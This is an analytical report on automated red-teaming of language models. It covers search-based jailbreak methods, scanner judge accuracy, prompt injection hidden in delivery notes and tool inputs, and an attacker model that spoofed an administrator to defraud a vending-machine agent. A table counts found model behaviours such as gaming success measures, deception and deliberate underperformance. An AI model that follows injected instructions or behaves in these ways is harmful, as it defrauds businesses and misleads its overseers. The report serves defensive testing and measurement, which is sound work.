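Quality-diversity search covers many kinds of attack by selecting the best prompt for each kind. In *Rainbow Teaming*, Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues (2024) at Meta used a grid of ten risk categories by ten attack styles. Each of the 100 cells holds the best prompt so far for that combination. In each round, the software takes a prompt from one cell, chooses another cell to improve, and has a language model rewrite the prompt to fit the new cell's risk and style. It discards the new prompt if it is too similar to the old one. Otherwise, the target model answers it, and a judge compares the reply with the one the new cell's current prompt produced. The software keeps whichever prompt drew the more harmful reply.

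A very successful prompt can therefore occupy only its own cell, and the software favours cells with weak prompts when it chooses where to work next. It can also adapt a prompt from one cell for use in another. Samvelyan and colleagues found that the full method beat both a version that ignored earlier prompts and one that revised each cell separately.

After 2,000 rounds, about 92% of the prompts in Samvelyan and colleagues' grid worked against small versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3. When Zhou and colleagues tried the same method against the larger Llama 3.1 70B, it succeeded only 18% of the time. The tasks also differed, because Samvelyan and colleagues counted any unsafe reply, while Zhou and colleagues asked for specific harmful behaviours from HarmBench, a public test set. A method can be good at finding some failure of each type but poor at producing the exact failure a tester asks for.

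Later versions keep more of the prompts the search finds. *RainbowPlus* (2025) stores several prompts in each cell and collected 10,418 distinct prompts against one model, compared with the 100 that a grid with one prompt per cell would have held. Its runs took 1.45 hours, compared with 13.5 hours for AutoDAN-Turbo, which first builds a library of strategies.

The methods differ as much in what they require as in how they search:

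| Method | Access to the target | Computing |
|---|---|---|
| PAIR | Outputs only | An attacking model and a judge; at most 90 target queries for each objective |
| TAP | Outputs only | An attacking model and an evaluator; several hundred calls in all for each objective |
| GCG | Weights | Hardware that can run the target and compute gradients; about 256,000 evaluations for each objective |
| Reinforcement learning | Outputs, and in some versions the target's probabilities | Hardware to train an attacking model, typically on thousands of objectives |
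| Rainbow Teaming | Outputs only | A large model to rewrite prompts and judge replies; about 2,000 rounds for one grid |

### The arithmetic of repetition

Software can also find rare failures by persistence. If each independent try succeeds with probability *p*, then *k* tries in a row all fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*k*, and the chance of at least one success is

```
1 − (1 − p)^k
```

Suppose a delivery note gets an assistant to issue a wrong refund 0.5% of the time. Ten tries, Garak's default for each prompt, would have about a 5% chance of exposing the problem. A hundred tries would have a 39% chance, and a thousand would have a 99.3% chance. A firm that stops at 100 therefore has a 61% chance of a clean report, even though a fraudster who automated a thousand tries would almost certainly get a refund.

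The formula also explains why two success rates may not be comparable. In one experiment, Samvelyan and colleagues generated four replies to each prompt and counted the prompt as successful if any reply was harmful. If each reply independently had a 20% chance of being harmful, that rule would give a success rate of 59%.

Real tries are not independent, so an estimate that assumes they are can be too high or too low. Repeating one prompt may add very little. Chao and colleagues set their targets to choose the most probable next token every time, so a prompt that fails once will nearly always fail again. Even when replies vary randomly, some prompts work more often than others. If one delivery note in ten works 5% of the time and the other nine never work, the average is 0.5%, as before, but a firm that picks one note at random and sends it a thousand times has only about a 10% chance of seeing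 a failure. Sending a thousand different notes would bring the chance back to about 99%, provided they really were different, because near-copies tend to succeed or fail together.

An adaptive attack has the opposite effect, because each failure informs the next attempt. Nasr and colleagues plotted the scores of their reinforcement learning attack on Data Sentinel, a defence that detects prompt injection. Scores were uniformly low at first, so an estimate of *p* from the early attempts would have been near zero. Midway through training, a few attempts got partly past the defence, and the attacker quickly refined them into one that worked.

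A test report should therefore state how many distinct attacks the tester sent, how often it repeated each one and whether it adapted them. Srivastava and colleagues add that a success rate from one session may not recur, so they suggest running the whole test several times and using the typical value.

### Agents that choose the attack

Zhou and colleagues built AutoRedTeamer, a system that uses two agents to choose among the many available methods.

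The first agent maintains a library of attacks. It searches an academic database for papers from the past year and scores each one on how new its method is and how well it reportedly works. It writes code for the promising methods and for combinations it devises, then tries them on a sample of harmful requests. If an attack succeeds less than 30% of the time, the agent revises the code. Zhou and colleagues started the library with four human-designed attacks, including PAIR, and the agent added eight.

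The second agent runs the tests. Given a category such as hate speech, it lists ways the harm could arise and writes test prompts for them. For each prompt, it picks an attack from the library, using a record of which attacks and sequences have worked on similar prompts and what they cost. A judge scores the reply, and a separate check replaces prompts that have drifted from the original category.

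AutoRedTeamer succeeded on 82% of HarmBench requests against Llama 3.1 70B, compared with 67% for AutoDAN-Turbo, the next best method. On GPT-4o, it scored 69%, below AutoDAN-Turbo's 76%. Against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, it reached 28%, while no other automated method passed 5% and a single jailbreak written by a human expert reached 14%. The paper-reading agent added only 7 percentage points against Llama, since the system scored 75% with just the four human attacks in its library.

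AutoRedTeamer's low number of model calls may matter more to a small team. It used 14 calls for each test case against Llama, plus 82 to build its library, while AutoDAN-Turbo needed about 60,000 before it started. But Zhou and colleagues tested AutoRedTeamer on models that only write text and left agents to future work, so the refund assistant would need an adapted version.

Later systems combine the families more closely. *TRAP* (2026), short for Tree-Guided Reinforcement-Augmented Probing, uses both tree search and reinforcement learning. The search attack in *The Attacker Moves Second* uses a grid like Rainbow Teaming's, and a language model writes eight new candidates in each round. It got past most of the published defences that Nasr and colleagues tried it on. People still made the important choices in that study, picking the attack that seemed most likely to work against each defence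 and designing scoring rules to suit.

Someone at the refund firm would have to make similar choices. PAIR and TAP need a written objective for each behaviour tested, so the work grows with the number of behaviours, as Samvelyan and colleagues observe. Rainbow Teaming replaces those objectives with the grid's two sets of labels, but it finds only what the labels cover. AutoRedTeamer can start from a category name, but "wrong refund" is a useful category only once the firm has explained its returns policy. With any of these methods, the firm also has to set the budget, supply test accounts so that no real money moves, and decide what counts as success.

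A person then has to read the successful attacks, because the search will exploit a flaw in the scoring rule as readily as a flaw in the target. In one test by Nasr and colleagues, the attacker was supposed to make a protected model output a chosen phrase. It learned to fill its prompt with copies of the phrase. This earned a high score because language models tend to continue a repeated pattern, but it revealed almost nothing about the defence. Nasr and colleagues therefore checked all their successful attacks by hand.

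## Can a scanner's scores be trusted?

One person can check a few dozen successful attacks by hand. A scan produces thousands of replies, so most teams will rely on the attack success rate (ASR). Erez, Hofman and colleagues (2026), in *When Scanners Lie*, define it for *N* attempts as

```
ASR(E) = (1/N) × the sum, over every attempt i, of  E(x_i, M(x_i))
```

Here *x_i* is an attack, *M(x_i)* is the target's reply, and *E* is the judge, which returns 1 if the attack succeeded and 0 otherwise. The rate is a function of *E* because a different judge can produce a different rate from the same attacks and replies.

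Suppose the refund firm sends its assistant 200 booby-trapped delivery notes. The assistant promises a refund in 30 replies but issues only four. A judge that searches the replies for a promise gives an ASR of 15%, and a judge that checks the order database gives 2%. Both figures are correct, but a manager who sees only the percentage cannot tell whether it counts promises or payments.

Judges also make mistakes. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, show how these affect the score. If *α* is the share of attempts that really succeed, then on average

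```
ASR = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)
```

The judge's true positive rate (TPR) is the share of successful attacks it labels as successes, and its false positive rate (FPR) is the share of failed attacks it labels as successes. In the paper's example, attacks succeed half the time against each of two systems and the judge is 80% accurate on both, yet the reported success rates are 46% and 60%. The judge misses more successes on the first system and counts more failed attacks as successes on the second. A buyer comparing these scores would wrongly conclude that the first system was safer.

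### Fujitsu's test of Garak's judges

Erez and colleagues at Fujitsu measured how much Garak's scores depend on its judges. They ran 25 of Garak's attack categories against Mistral Small, Cohere's Command A and OpenAI's GPT-5-mini. They used up to 100 prompts per category and did three runs per model, collecting about 23,000 pairs of prompts and replies.

They then scored each reply twice, once with Garak's default judge for that category and once with Grok-4.1, a language model from xAI, given general instructions on what counts as a successful attack. About 82% of Garak's built-in judges are rules rather than models. The two judges disagreed on more than 5% of replies in 22 of the 25 categories, and on more than half of replies in six categories. The 5% threshold is arbitrary, but most of the 22 categories were well above it.

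Disagreement does not show which judge is right. For the 22 categories, the team therefore had a third model, GPT-5.2, work through a checklist and give its own verdict without seeing the other two. Measured against this verifier, Garak's default judges were right 72% of the time and Grok-4.1 was right 89% of the time. The averages hide large differences:

| Category | Garak's default judge | Grok-4.1 |
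|---|---|---|
| Leak Replay (recalling training data) | 88.0% | 79.0% |
| TAP (the tree search) | 82.1% | 74.6% |
| AV Spam Scanning (text that security software blocks) | 100.0% | 97.8% |
| ANSI Escape (hidden terminal commands) | 89.3% | 89.0% |
| Latent Injection | 89.3% | 91.3% |
| Topic (engaging with controversial subjects) | 51.2% | 59.5% |
| MalwareGen (requests for malware) | 20.7% | 95.3% |
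| Misleading (false claims) | 2.0% | 93.7% |

The default judges did better in the first four categories, although the gap for ANSI Escape is too small to matter. In all of these except TAP, a successful reply tends to contain recognisable text, which a simple rule can detect. In the Misleading category, the default judge gave the wrong yes/no answer 98% of the time. Reversing its verdicts would make it very accurate, so it and the verifier were probably applying different definitions of success. Neither judge did well on Topic, and Erez and colleagues suggest that low accuracy from both judges may mean that the test is ambiguous.

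The verifier makes mistakes too. On a sample of 200 replies, it agreed 93% of the time with the paper's first author, the only person who labelled them. In 10 of the 14 disagreements, it counted a success where the author saw none. A second person might well have disagreed with some of the author's labels. In a test reported in *Few-Shot Truly Benign DPO Attack for Jailbreaking LLMs* (2026), two people agreed with each other on only 76% of replies, while a model-based judge agreed with each of them on more than 81%.

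If the 93% figure holds across the 22 categories, Grok-4.1 would agree with the human on 82% to 96% of replies, depending on how often it and the verifier made the same mistakes. The default judges would agree on 65% to 79%. Grok-4.1's worst case is still better than the default judges' best case, so its lead is more trustworthy than the exact figure of 89%.

Model-based judges also disagree with each other. *MultiBreak* (2026) scored the same attacks with two recent judges, and the success rates for two of the targets differed by about 30%. Adding judges may not help. Erez and colleagues found that a majority vote among Grok-4.1, GPT-4o and Microsoft's Phi-4 was right 88.1% of the time, slightly less often than Grok-4.1 alone.

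### What better judging costs

One full scan in the Fujitsu study cost about $15 before the team replaced any judges ($14.86 in the paper's text, $14.38 in a figure caption). Using Grok-4.1 as the judge for every category added $5.25. Almost half of its input text came from Latent Injection, because those prompts contain whole documents.

Replacing only the worst judges was much cheaper. The first few replacements raised overall accuracy from 72% to 81.9% for an extra 15 cents, and the next group raised it to 88.6% for a total of $1.66. Accuracy peaked at 89.9% after 17 replacements, then fell to 89.3% when Grok-4.1 also replaced the default judges in the categories where they were more accurate.

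The price should not deter even a very small firm, though the figures leave out the cost of running the verifier, which set the order for replacing judges. The refund firm could use the published results as a guide. It would keep the default judge for latent injection, where a new one would cost the most and gain two percentage points, and replace the judge for malware requests if it ran that test. Someone would still have to connect the new judge and read a sample of its verdicts.

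Fujitsu researchers had found similar problems in older tools in *Insights and Current Gaps in Open-Source LLM Vulnerability Scanners* (Brokman, Hofman and colleagues, 2024). They compared Garak, PyRIT, Giskard and Meta's CyberSecEval, sending about 5,000 prompts to four models and labelling more than 1,000 replies by hand. Garak had the widest margin of error, 26%, in a set of tests where it reported that only 23% of attacks succeeded. The team equates that margin with a 37% error rate in detecting successful attacks. PyRIT's model-based judges were the most reliable overall.

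Some of the mistakes were simple. One of Garak's rules missed a successful jailbreak because the reply lacked a colon that the rule required. A Giskard rule treated the word "unethical" as a sign of refusal, even though it appeared in a reply that agreed to write unethical content. A PyRIT judge identified half of a reply as harmful but passed the reply because the other half was a refusal.

Brokman and colleagues proposed that a scanner should be allowed to claim it detects a type of vulnerability only if its judge meets a minimum accuracy on that type. All four tools have changed since then, and the Brokman study measured error differently from the 2026 study, so the two sets of figures do not show whether Garak's judges have improved.

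### Comparing one score with another

A firm might use a scanner to choose between two models or to test whether a fix worked. An inaccurate judge can still be useful for these comparisons if it makes the same mistakes on both sides, but often nobody has checked whether it does.

Krishna, Rastogi and Galinkin (2025), in *Weakest Link in the Chain*, used Garak to compare three models that reason step by step before answering with three similar models that do not. They concluded that the reasoning models were slightly more robust, with an average attack success rate of 42.5% against 45.5% for the others. This three-point gap is small beside the 28% error rate Fujitsu later measured for Garak's default judges. Reasoning models also write differently. DeepSeek-R1, for example, includes its reasoning in the reply, which could trigger a string-matching rule more or less often than a plain answer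 would. The gap on malware requests was much larger (65.5% versus 84.4%), but in Fujitsu's tests of other models, Garak's default judge for that category was right only about a fifth of the time.

Two scores can also count different things. Chouldechova and colleagues re-examined a paper that reported 89% success for its own jailbreak method and 31% for GCG, the gradient attack. The paper's method had 392 attempts at each request and needed only one success, while GCG had a single attempt. To see how much repetition alone could achieve, the team sent 160 requests with no jailbreak to a version of Llama 2, 50 times each at a very random setting. At least one reply counted as a success for 83% of the requests. The best of 17 jailbreaks in an earlier study had scored 88% on the same model, though with a different judge.

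A scanner's test prompts may not be harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues reviewed ten prompts that were supposed to violate OpenAI's policy on political activities. They judged that answering would clearly violate the policy for one prompt, be borderline for seven, and be clearly allowed for two. If a product answers an allowed question, the scanner records a failure that the product's owner would not want to fix.

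When the refund firm tests a fix, it can avoid most of these problems by using the same attacks, number of tries and judge before and after. It should also read some replies from both runs. If the new instructions make the assistant apologise more, a judge that looks for apologetic phrases will count more refusals, even if the assistant still pays out.

### Dreadnode's 85%

Dreadnode, an AI security company, sells a platform that takes over much of the work a PyRIT user does. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (Dheekonda, Pearce and Landers, 2026) describes its red-teaming agent. The user says in plain language what to test, and the agent chooses among more than 45 attack methods, 450 ways of rewriting a prompt and 130 judges, then writes and runs a Python script. The platform then grades each result by severity, labels it with categories from OWASP and other security frameworks,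 and can produce a PDF report for managers. It is partly meant for people who do not specialise in red-teaming, so a team like the refund firm's is a natural customer.

The paper's main demonstration is a test of Llama Scout, an open-weight model from Meta. The agent pursued 68 harmful goals with three attack methods: TAP, a related graph-based search, and Crescendo, which starts with an innocent conversation and gradually escalates its requests. It made 674 attacks, involving 7,727 separate tries, in about three hours without anyone writing code. The reported attack success rate was 85%.

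The paper's own results table supports a lower figure:

| Result | Number | Share of 674 attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Findings | 573 | 85.0% |
| Full jailbreaks | 401 | 59.5% |
| Partial compliance | 20 | 3.0% |
| Refusals | 253 | 37.5% |

The 85% is the number of findings, 573, divided by the number of attacks. Dheekonda and colleagues define a finding as a record of "a specific vulnerability or safety failure", which should exclude refusals. But full jailbreaks and partial compliance total only 421. If each attack produced at most one finding, at least 152 findings must have been refusals.

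The severity grades also suggest that the platform counted a refusal as a finding whenever its score reached 0.3. The platform scores each result from 0 to 1, and a score from 0.3 up to 0.5 makes it a low-severity finding. There were 152 low-severity findings, while the critical, high and medium ones add up to exactly 421. Without the refusals, the success rate would be 62.5%, or 59.5% for full jailbreaks alone.

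Even 59.5% is a poor result for Llama Scout, but it isn't the chance that a single message will work, because each attack averaged more than 11 tries. The paper also gives success rates of 100% for both Crescendo and the graph-based search, and 96% for TAP. Those three rates can't average as low as 85%, so they must measure something different, perhaps the share of goals that each method achieved at least once.

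All these figures depend on one judge, Kimi K2, which also wrote the attacks. Dheekonda and colleagues acknowledge that automated judges can overestimate severity or mistake partial compliance for a full jailbreak. Their platform lets a user correct any verdict and then recalculates the totals. A customer should correct any wrong verdicts before showing the PDF to anyone. The framework labels depend on the goal and the type of attack, so a refusal that the platform counts as a finding can carry the same official-looking label as a real failure.

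### When real failures are rare

The judge scored more than half the attacks on Llama Scout as successful. A firm that has already fixed its obvious problems should expect far fewer attacks to succeed, so false alarms matter much more.

Suppose 2% of the refund assistant's replies are real failures, and the judge is right 90% of the time whether or not a reply is a failure. In a scan of 1,000 replies:

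| | Judge flags it | Judge passes it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real failure | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| No failure | 98 | 882 | 980 |
| Total | 116 | 884 | 1,000 |

The scanner reports an ASR of 11.6%, almost six times the true rate, and 98 of its 116 flags (about 84%) are false. If half the replies had been real failures, only 10% of the same judge's flags would have been false. The judge is equally accurate in both cases, but when failures are rare it has many more harmless replies to misjudge.

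The score is also almost useless for measuring progress. If the firm halves the true failure rate from 2% to 1%, the reported rate falls only from 11.6% to 10.8%, and even an assistant that never failed would have a reported rate of 10%.

The 90% assumption is realistic. *ATTCK-R* (2026), a paper on long jailbreak conversations, estimates that its judge wrongly flags about 12% of harmless conversations and misses about 15% of harmful ones. It puts the resulting error in the success rate at about 2.5 percentage points. By Chouldechova and colleagues' formula, the error is that small only if the true success rate is between about 35% and 54%. If the true rate were 2%, the same judge would report more than 13%.

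*An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) tested six judges on replies that people had already labelled. In one set, 73 of 330 replies were successful attacks. A judge from the public test set JailbreakBench was 85.5% accurate on this set, but only 64.7% of its flags were right, which works out to 30 false flags out of 85. Successful attacks were ten times as common in this set as in the refund example.

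The best of the six, JADES, reached 95.2% accuracy on the same replies. It splits each harmful request into smaller questions and scores the answer to each, whereas the JailbreakBench judge gives a single verdict. Mu, an independent researcher, notes that the paper introducing JADES also supplied one of the two sets of replies, but JADES came first on the other set too. The refund firm could do the same by asking its judge separately whether the order was past its return date, whether the assistant agreed to a refund and whether it issued one.

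If the firm sends 5,000 prompts, the same rates would produce 580 flags, of which 90 would be real failures. Someone would have to sort the flags, which would take almost ten hours at a minute each. The judge would also have passed ten other failures.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) gives reason to doubt that having a second judge check the first one's flags will work. Researchers in Munich and Montreal collected replies that one automated judge, a version of StrongREJECT, had flagged as harmful, and had people label 6,642 of them. The people considered 5,205 (78%) harmless, by the paper's counts (it prints the percentages for harmful and harmless the wrong way round). The researchers then tried four other judges on a balanced selection of the replies, and on average these did only slightly better than a coin flip. Flagged replies are harder to judge than those in an ordinary scan, so the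 result does not mean that judges are useless in general, but flagged replies are what a second judge would have to sort.

The same study shows how persistent attacks can inflate a score. One of its attacks, Best-of-N, sends up to 10,000 slightly altered copies of a request and counts as a success if the judge flags any reply as harmful. Each harmless reply is another chance for the judge to flag one by mistake. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless replies, and its mistakes are independent, it has a 63% chance of flagging at least one of 100 harmless replies and counting a failed attack as a success.

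The researchers suggest multiplying the score by the share of flags that turn out to be real. The refund firm could estimate that share by reading a random 50 of its 580 flags. If eight were real, it would multiply the reported 11.6% by 16%, for an estimate of about 1.9%. That is close to the true rate of 2%, though a sample of 50 leaves a wide margin of error and the correction ignores failures that the judge missed.

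Checking the order database is a better way to catch wrong refunds. If that check raised a false alarm on only one in 1,000 harmless cases, about 95% of its flags would be right, even with a true failure rate of 2%. Failures that only show up in the text, such as abusive replies or bad advice, would still need the harder sorting.

### What a clean result means

Now suppose the firm sends 100 delivery notes and none works. If each note independently had a 3% chance of success, all 100 would fail about 4.8% of the time (0.97^100). A clean result therefore rules out only success rates above about 3%, at the usual 95% confidence level. If fraudsters tried 1,000 such notes, a 3% rate would mean about 30 wrong refunds.

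If *n* independent tries produce no successes, the true success rate could still be as high as roughly 3/*n*. To bring that limit down to 1%, the firm needs 300 tries without a success, and for 0.1%, 3,000.

The limit depends on how many attempts are independent. With Garak's default of ten attempts per prompt, 100 attempts may amount to only ten independent ones, and a clean result is then compatible with a true failure rate as high as 26%.

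The calculation also assumes that the judge notices successful attacks. If it misses half of them, 100 clean verdicts are consistent with a true success rate of almost 6%. If it misses all of them, no number of clean verdicts can support an upper limit on that rate. This could happen if the judge reads only the replies and the replies don't mention the refunds.

The 3% limit also applies only to the kind of attack the firm tried. If all 100 notes were variations on one English template, the limit applies only to notes from that template. A fraudster can write in another language or adapt each note to the assistant's last reply, and defences that stop stored attacks often fail against adaptive ones. Tests with delivery notes also provide no evidence about attacks by a customer who argues with the assistant in the chat window.

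## Do automated attacks match expert human red-teamers?

After a clean scan, the refund firm could spend more on software or hire a professional red-teamer. The better choice depends on what the firm wants. If it has a set goal, such as triggering a wrong refund, it needs the attacker most likely to reach it. It may also care about the test's length and cost, how many kinds of failure it uncovers, and whether any are new. Someone also has to judge whether a reply would do harm. An attacker can be good at one of these and poor at another, and most published comparisons focus on success at a set goal.

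"Automated" also has several meanings, including library scans, adaptive search and, in some studies, just a person using a script.

### Static attacks and adaptive search

Nasr and colleagues attacked 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. The papers introducing most of these defences had reported attack success rates near zero. Their adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

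They tested eight of the defences on AgentDojo, a public set of tasks for agents that use tools. The agent does office work, such as looking up who is coming to a meeting, and the attacker hides instructions in the material it reads. AgentDojo supplies a static attack of its own, a fixed template, so the team could compare the template with its search on the same targets:

| Model | Added defence | Static template | Adaptive search | Median queries to first success |
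|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | None | 30% | 100% | 13 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 14 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 46 |
| MetaSecAlign 70B | Spotlighting | 1% | 99% | 37 |
| MetaSecAlign 70B | Prompt Sandwiching | 4% | 99% | 37 |
| GPT-5 Mini | None | 0% | 75% | 58 |
| GPT-5 Mini | Spotlighting | 0% | 47% | 73.5 |
| GPT-5 Mini | Prompt Sandwiching | 0% | 69% | 38 |

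Spotlighting marks trusted text so that the model gives it more weight. Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted material. PIGuard is a classifier meant to detect prompt injections, and MetaSecAlign is a version of Llama 3.3 fine-tuned to resist such injections.

In the main text, Nasr and colleagues report that static attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, while search succeeded more than 95% of the time. In the full results, search reached at least 95% against both defences on three of the four models, but only 47% and 69% on GPT-5 Mini. The 1% figure is for MetaSecAlign, a model already trained to resist injections. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, the static template got past Spotlighting 28% of the time.

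For anyone buying a scan, the most important row is GPT-5 Mini with no added defence. The template never worked on it but search succeeded in 75% of cases, so a scanner that relied on the template would have given a vulnerable model a perfect score. Garak sends many different attacks and would probably do better than one template, unless the model's developer had trained against Garak's public library.

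### A crowd, an individual and a search

Nasr and colleagues compared automated search with people by running a contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. Participants wrote injections for AgentDojo tasks, watched the agent's reasoning and tool calls, and tried again. The paper reports contest results for five of the 12 defences, although its table of experiments lists eight.

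The contest and the automated search shared 29 scenarios. In each, at least one participant succeeded, while the search succeeded in 69% of them with up to 800 queries per scenario. The team concludes that developers cannot yet rely on automated methods alone to find every vulnerability.

That is a reasonable conclusion, but the 100% is the combined success rate of many people. Usually fewer than 500 people tried any one scenario, but if even 100 people each had an independent 5% chance of success, at least one would succeed 99.4% of the time. The automated search ran only once on each scenario, and the team expects that several runs would have raised its score significantly.

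A small firm would hire one or two testers, so the scores of individuals are more relevant. Only three participants attempted all 29 scenarios. The best succeeded in 75%, about two scenarios more than the search, which beat the other two participants. This suggests that one run of a good search is roughly as successful as one strong contestant. The evidence is thin, because it comes from three people who chose how much effort to put into each scenario. The contest was also open to beginners, so these three may not have been experts.

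The contest's success rates per submission are even harder to interpret. Against Gemini 2.5 Flash, 28.8% of submissions succeeded without Spotlighting and 43.7% succeeded with it. It is more likely that the two challenges drew different people, or that some participants resubmitted attacks they knew would work, than that Spotlighting helped attackers that much. A few rows show 0.0%, including those for GPT-5 in a travel task with and without a defence. Rounding could hide a handful of successes among thousands of attempts, but these rows fit poorly with the claim that participants defeated every challenge.

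### People with and without scripts

The largest data set favours automation. Dreadnode, the company whose agent attacked Llama Scout, also runs Crucible, a free site where anyone can attack protected language models, typically to extract a secret that the model has been instructed to keep. Mulla, Dawson and colleagues (2025), in *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming*, analysed 214,271 attempts by 1,674 users on 30 challenges. They treated each user's work on each challenge as one case. Users solved 69.5% of the cases in which they automated any of their attempts, compared with 47.6% of those they worked on entirely by hand.

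This study compares people with other people, because the automated attacks were scripts that users ran, with sample code from the site to start from. In 187 of the 347 automated cases, the user also had manual sessions on the same challenge. Users solved 63.1% of these mixed cases and 76.9% of the purely automated ones.

The users also chose their own methods, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. Mulla and colleagues point out that people have little reason to write a script for a challenge they can solve by hand in a few minutes, so automation tends to appear on harder challenges. But a rough check using the paper's results for each challenge suggests that the choice of challenge explains very little of the gap. If the manual users had faced the same mix of challenges as the automated cases, they would have solved about 48%, almost exactly their actual rate. Automation also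 had the higher solve rate on 25 of the 30 challenges, though several of those comparisons depend on one or two automated solutions.

Differences in skill and persistence could explain much more. The median user made 18 attempts in total, and 41.1% of users never solved anything. Someone who typed three messages and left counts as a manual failure, whereas someone who wrote a script had already shown some skill and commitment. Automated sessions averaged 472.5 attempts, compared with 8.0 for manual sessions.

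The labelling method widened this difference. The researchers first classed sessions of ten or fewer requests as manual and those of more than 1,000 as automated, then used a trained classifier and two language models for less obvious cases. Claude 3.7 identified 580 automated sessions, while GPT-4o identified 881. The researchers acknowledge that they probably labelled some manual sessions as automated, particularly those with a regular rhythm, which would count some persistent people's successes as automated ones.

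Dreadnode sells automated red-teaming, which is another reason for caution, although the paper discloses most of these problems. The data support the narrower claim that users who wrote scripts solved more challenges than users of mixed skill who did not. Because the study does not separate experts from beginners, it cannot show how a script compares with an expert.

Two of the paper's examples show what each approach is good at. In one session labelled as automated, the attacker got a chatbot to reveal a forbidden database table on attempt 614, by slightly misspelling the table's name. Few people would have continued through 613 failures. In another challenge, a person extracted the secret in 12 attempts by presenting the request as a guessing game.

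### Frontier models as attackers

The models that write attacks have improved since these studies. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo et al., 2026) describes an attacker that OpenAI researchers trained from GPT-5.5 with reinforcement learning. It practised against a varied group of models that were learning to resist it at the same time. The training used about as much computing as the reinforcement learning stage of an OpenAI production model. During a test, GPT-Red can send an attack to the target, read what the target did, revise the attack and try again.

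The researchers compared GPT-Red with human attackers on scenarios from a public prompt-injection contest held in late 2025. They removed the human-written attack from each scenario, had a model write a replacement, and used GPT-5.1 as the target. Ordinary GPT-5.5, writing a single attack without testing it first, did about as well on average as the human attackers. It did much better when it could query the target, and GPT-Red did best, substantially outperforming the humans.

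This changes the result for success at a set goal, at least for prompt injection. In the 2025 contest, a search that used Gemini 2.5 Pro to write its attacks did about as well as a strong individual contestant. By mid-2026, a newer general-purpose model could match the average contest attack on its first attempt.

The change is smaller than it may sound, for two reasons. The human attacks were stored text that nobody could revise, while GPT-Red could adapt its attacks to GPT-5.1. The researchers also compared average success rates, which is an easier standard than beating the best of several hundred people in every scenario. Wallace and colleagues caution that GPT-Red is not universally better than human red-teamers, who may find scenarios or types of attack that it misses. It has also had less training on attacks through images, attacks spread over several messages, and jailbreaks that seek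 harmful content.

Another of OpenAI's tests is close to the refund firm's situation. The company's office had a vending machine run by an AI agent, which talked to customers on Slack, changed prices and ordered stock. The researchers gave GPT-Red a description of the system, a simulation to practise on and three goals:

- cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents
- order a new item worth more than $100 and offer it for 50 cents
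- cancel another customer's order

GPT-Red achieved all three. In its attack on the real machine, it used false details to make a message look like it came from a trusted administrator. The demonstration didn't compare GPT-Red with human testers, but it shows that software can now carry out fraud against a small shop's agent once someone has specified the fraud.

The refund firm should not expect its own tools to perform as well, because OpenAI built GPT-Red to test and improve OpenAI's products. The firm could use a general-purpose model as the attacker in PyRIT, if it finds one that will write attacks. OpenAI's results suggest that such a model would work on easier targets but fall behind GPT-Red on harder ones. In ten data-theft tasks against a coding agent, GPT-5.5 kept up with GPT-Red on the easy tasks and then stalled, while GPT-Red kept finding successful attacks.

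OpenAI later trained GPT-5.6 on GPT-Red's attacks. When the researchers replayed the human attacks from the 2025 contest, none worked on the new model, but GPT-Red still succeeded in the same setting on less than 4% of attempts. Even good human attacks therefore lose their value when they are reused as a static set, as happens when a firm pays an expert for a test and then only reruns the expert's prompts.

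### Speed and cost

Mulla and colleagues report that manual solutions on Crucible took a median of 1.5 minutes, compared with 11.6 minutes for automated ones. That makes manual solutions almost eight times as fast, although the paper also gives the figure as 5.2 times. Neither ratio is much use to a buyer, because both cover only successful attempts and people solve easy challenges manually without writing a script. The paper is also inconsistent about individual challenges. Its text gives a median of 167 minutes for manual solutions to the database challenge, but its results table shows no manual solutions to that challenge.

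Nasr and colleagues measured effort in queries, and the people in their contest collectively needed fewer than the automated search, which usually stopped improving after 100 to 200. But a query takes much less work for software than for a person, who has to read the last reply and think of something new. A fair comparison would use money or working hours, and the team warns that even the number of attempts means different things for people and software.

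The available prices suggest that software is much cheaper per attempt. The contest offered $20,000 in prizes for 40 challenges, an average of $500 each, excluding the organisers' time. PAIR's attacks on Vicuna cost less than three cents each, though Vicuna was an easy target. Dheekonda and colleagues subtitled their paper "From Weeks to Hours". Their test of Llama Scout took about three hours, but it used only software, so it doesn't show how long a human team would have needed. The price also depends on the method, since TAP needed an average of 25.4 tries per goal, compared with 9.4 for Crescendo and 8.6 for the graph-based search.

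These prices exclude the hours people spend setting up the test and sorting the flagged replies. An expert tester needs the same access and product description, but should have checked each finding before reporting it. For the refund firm, software's advantage is therefore largest in repeated tests, because the firm pays for most of the set-up once and can rerun the attacks after every change.

### Breadth

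The most striking result on breadth comes from Wei and colleagues, who also compared their search with people. Three AI safety experts with the same query budget found 12 vulnerabilities, against the search's 47, and the search did better in every category:

| Category | Experts | Published templates | Search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaming the measure of success | 3 | 4 | 10 |
| Deceptive behaviour | 4 | 5 | 11 |
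| Disclosing private data | 2 | 3 | 7 |
| Deliberate underperformance | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| Misusing tools | 2 | 3 | 8 |
| Misleading reasoning | 0 | 1 | 5 |
| Total | 12 | 18 | 47 |

The middle column raises doubts about the experts' score. Published jailbreak templates exposed 18 vulnerabilities, 50% more than the experts found. A professional tester would normally try well-known templates early on because they take almost no effort to use. Either these experts were not very good at attacking models or the study's protocol kept them from using the usual tools. The paper describes the protocol only as structured and inspired by industry practice.

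The size of the equal budget is also unclear. The main search had a limit of 1,000 prompts, so three experts sharing the same allowance would have had about 333 each. At the reported speed of 120 prompts a minute, the search would reach that limit in just over eight minutes. But the paper also compares the methods over a 20-hour run, which is long enough for 144,000 prompts at that speed. The number of hours the experts worked matters a great deal, and it cannot be worked out from the query budget. A query budget also suits software better than experts, who may spend half an hour studying a system before sending a message.

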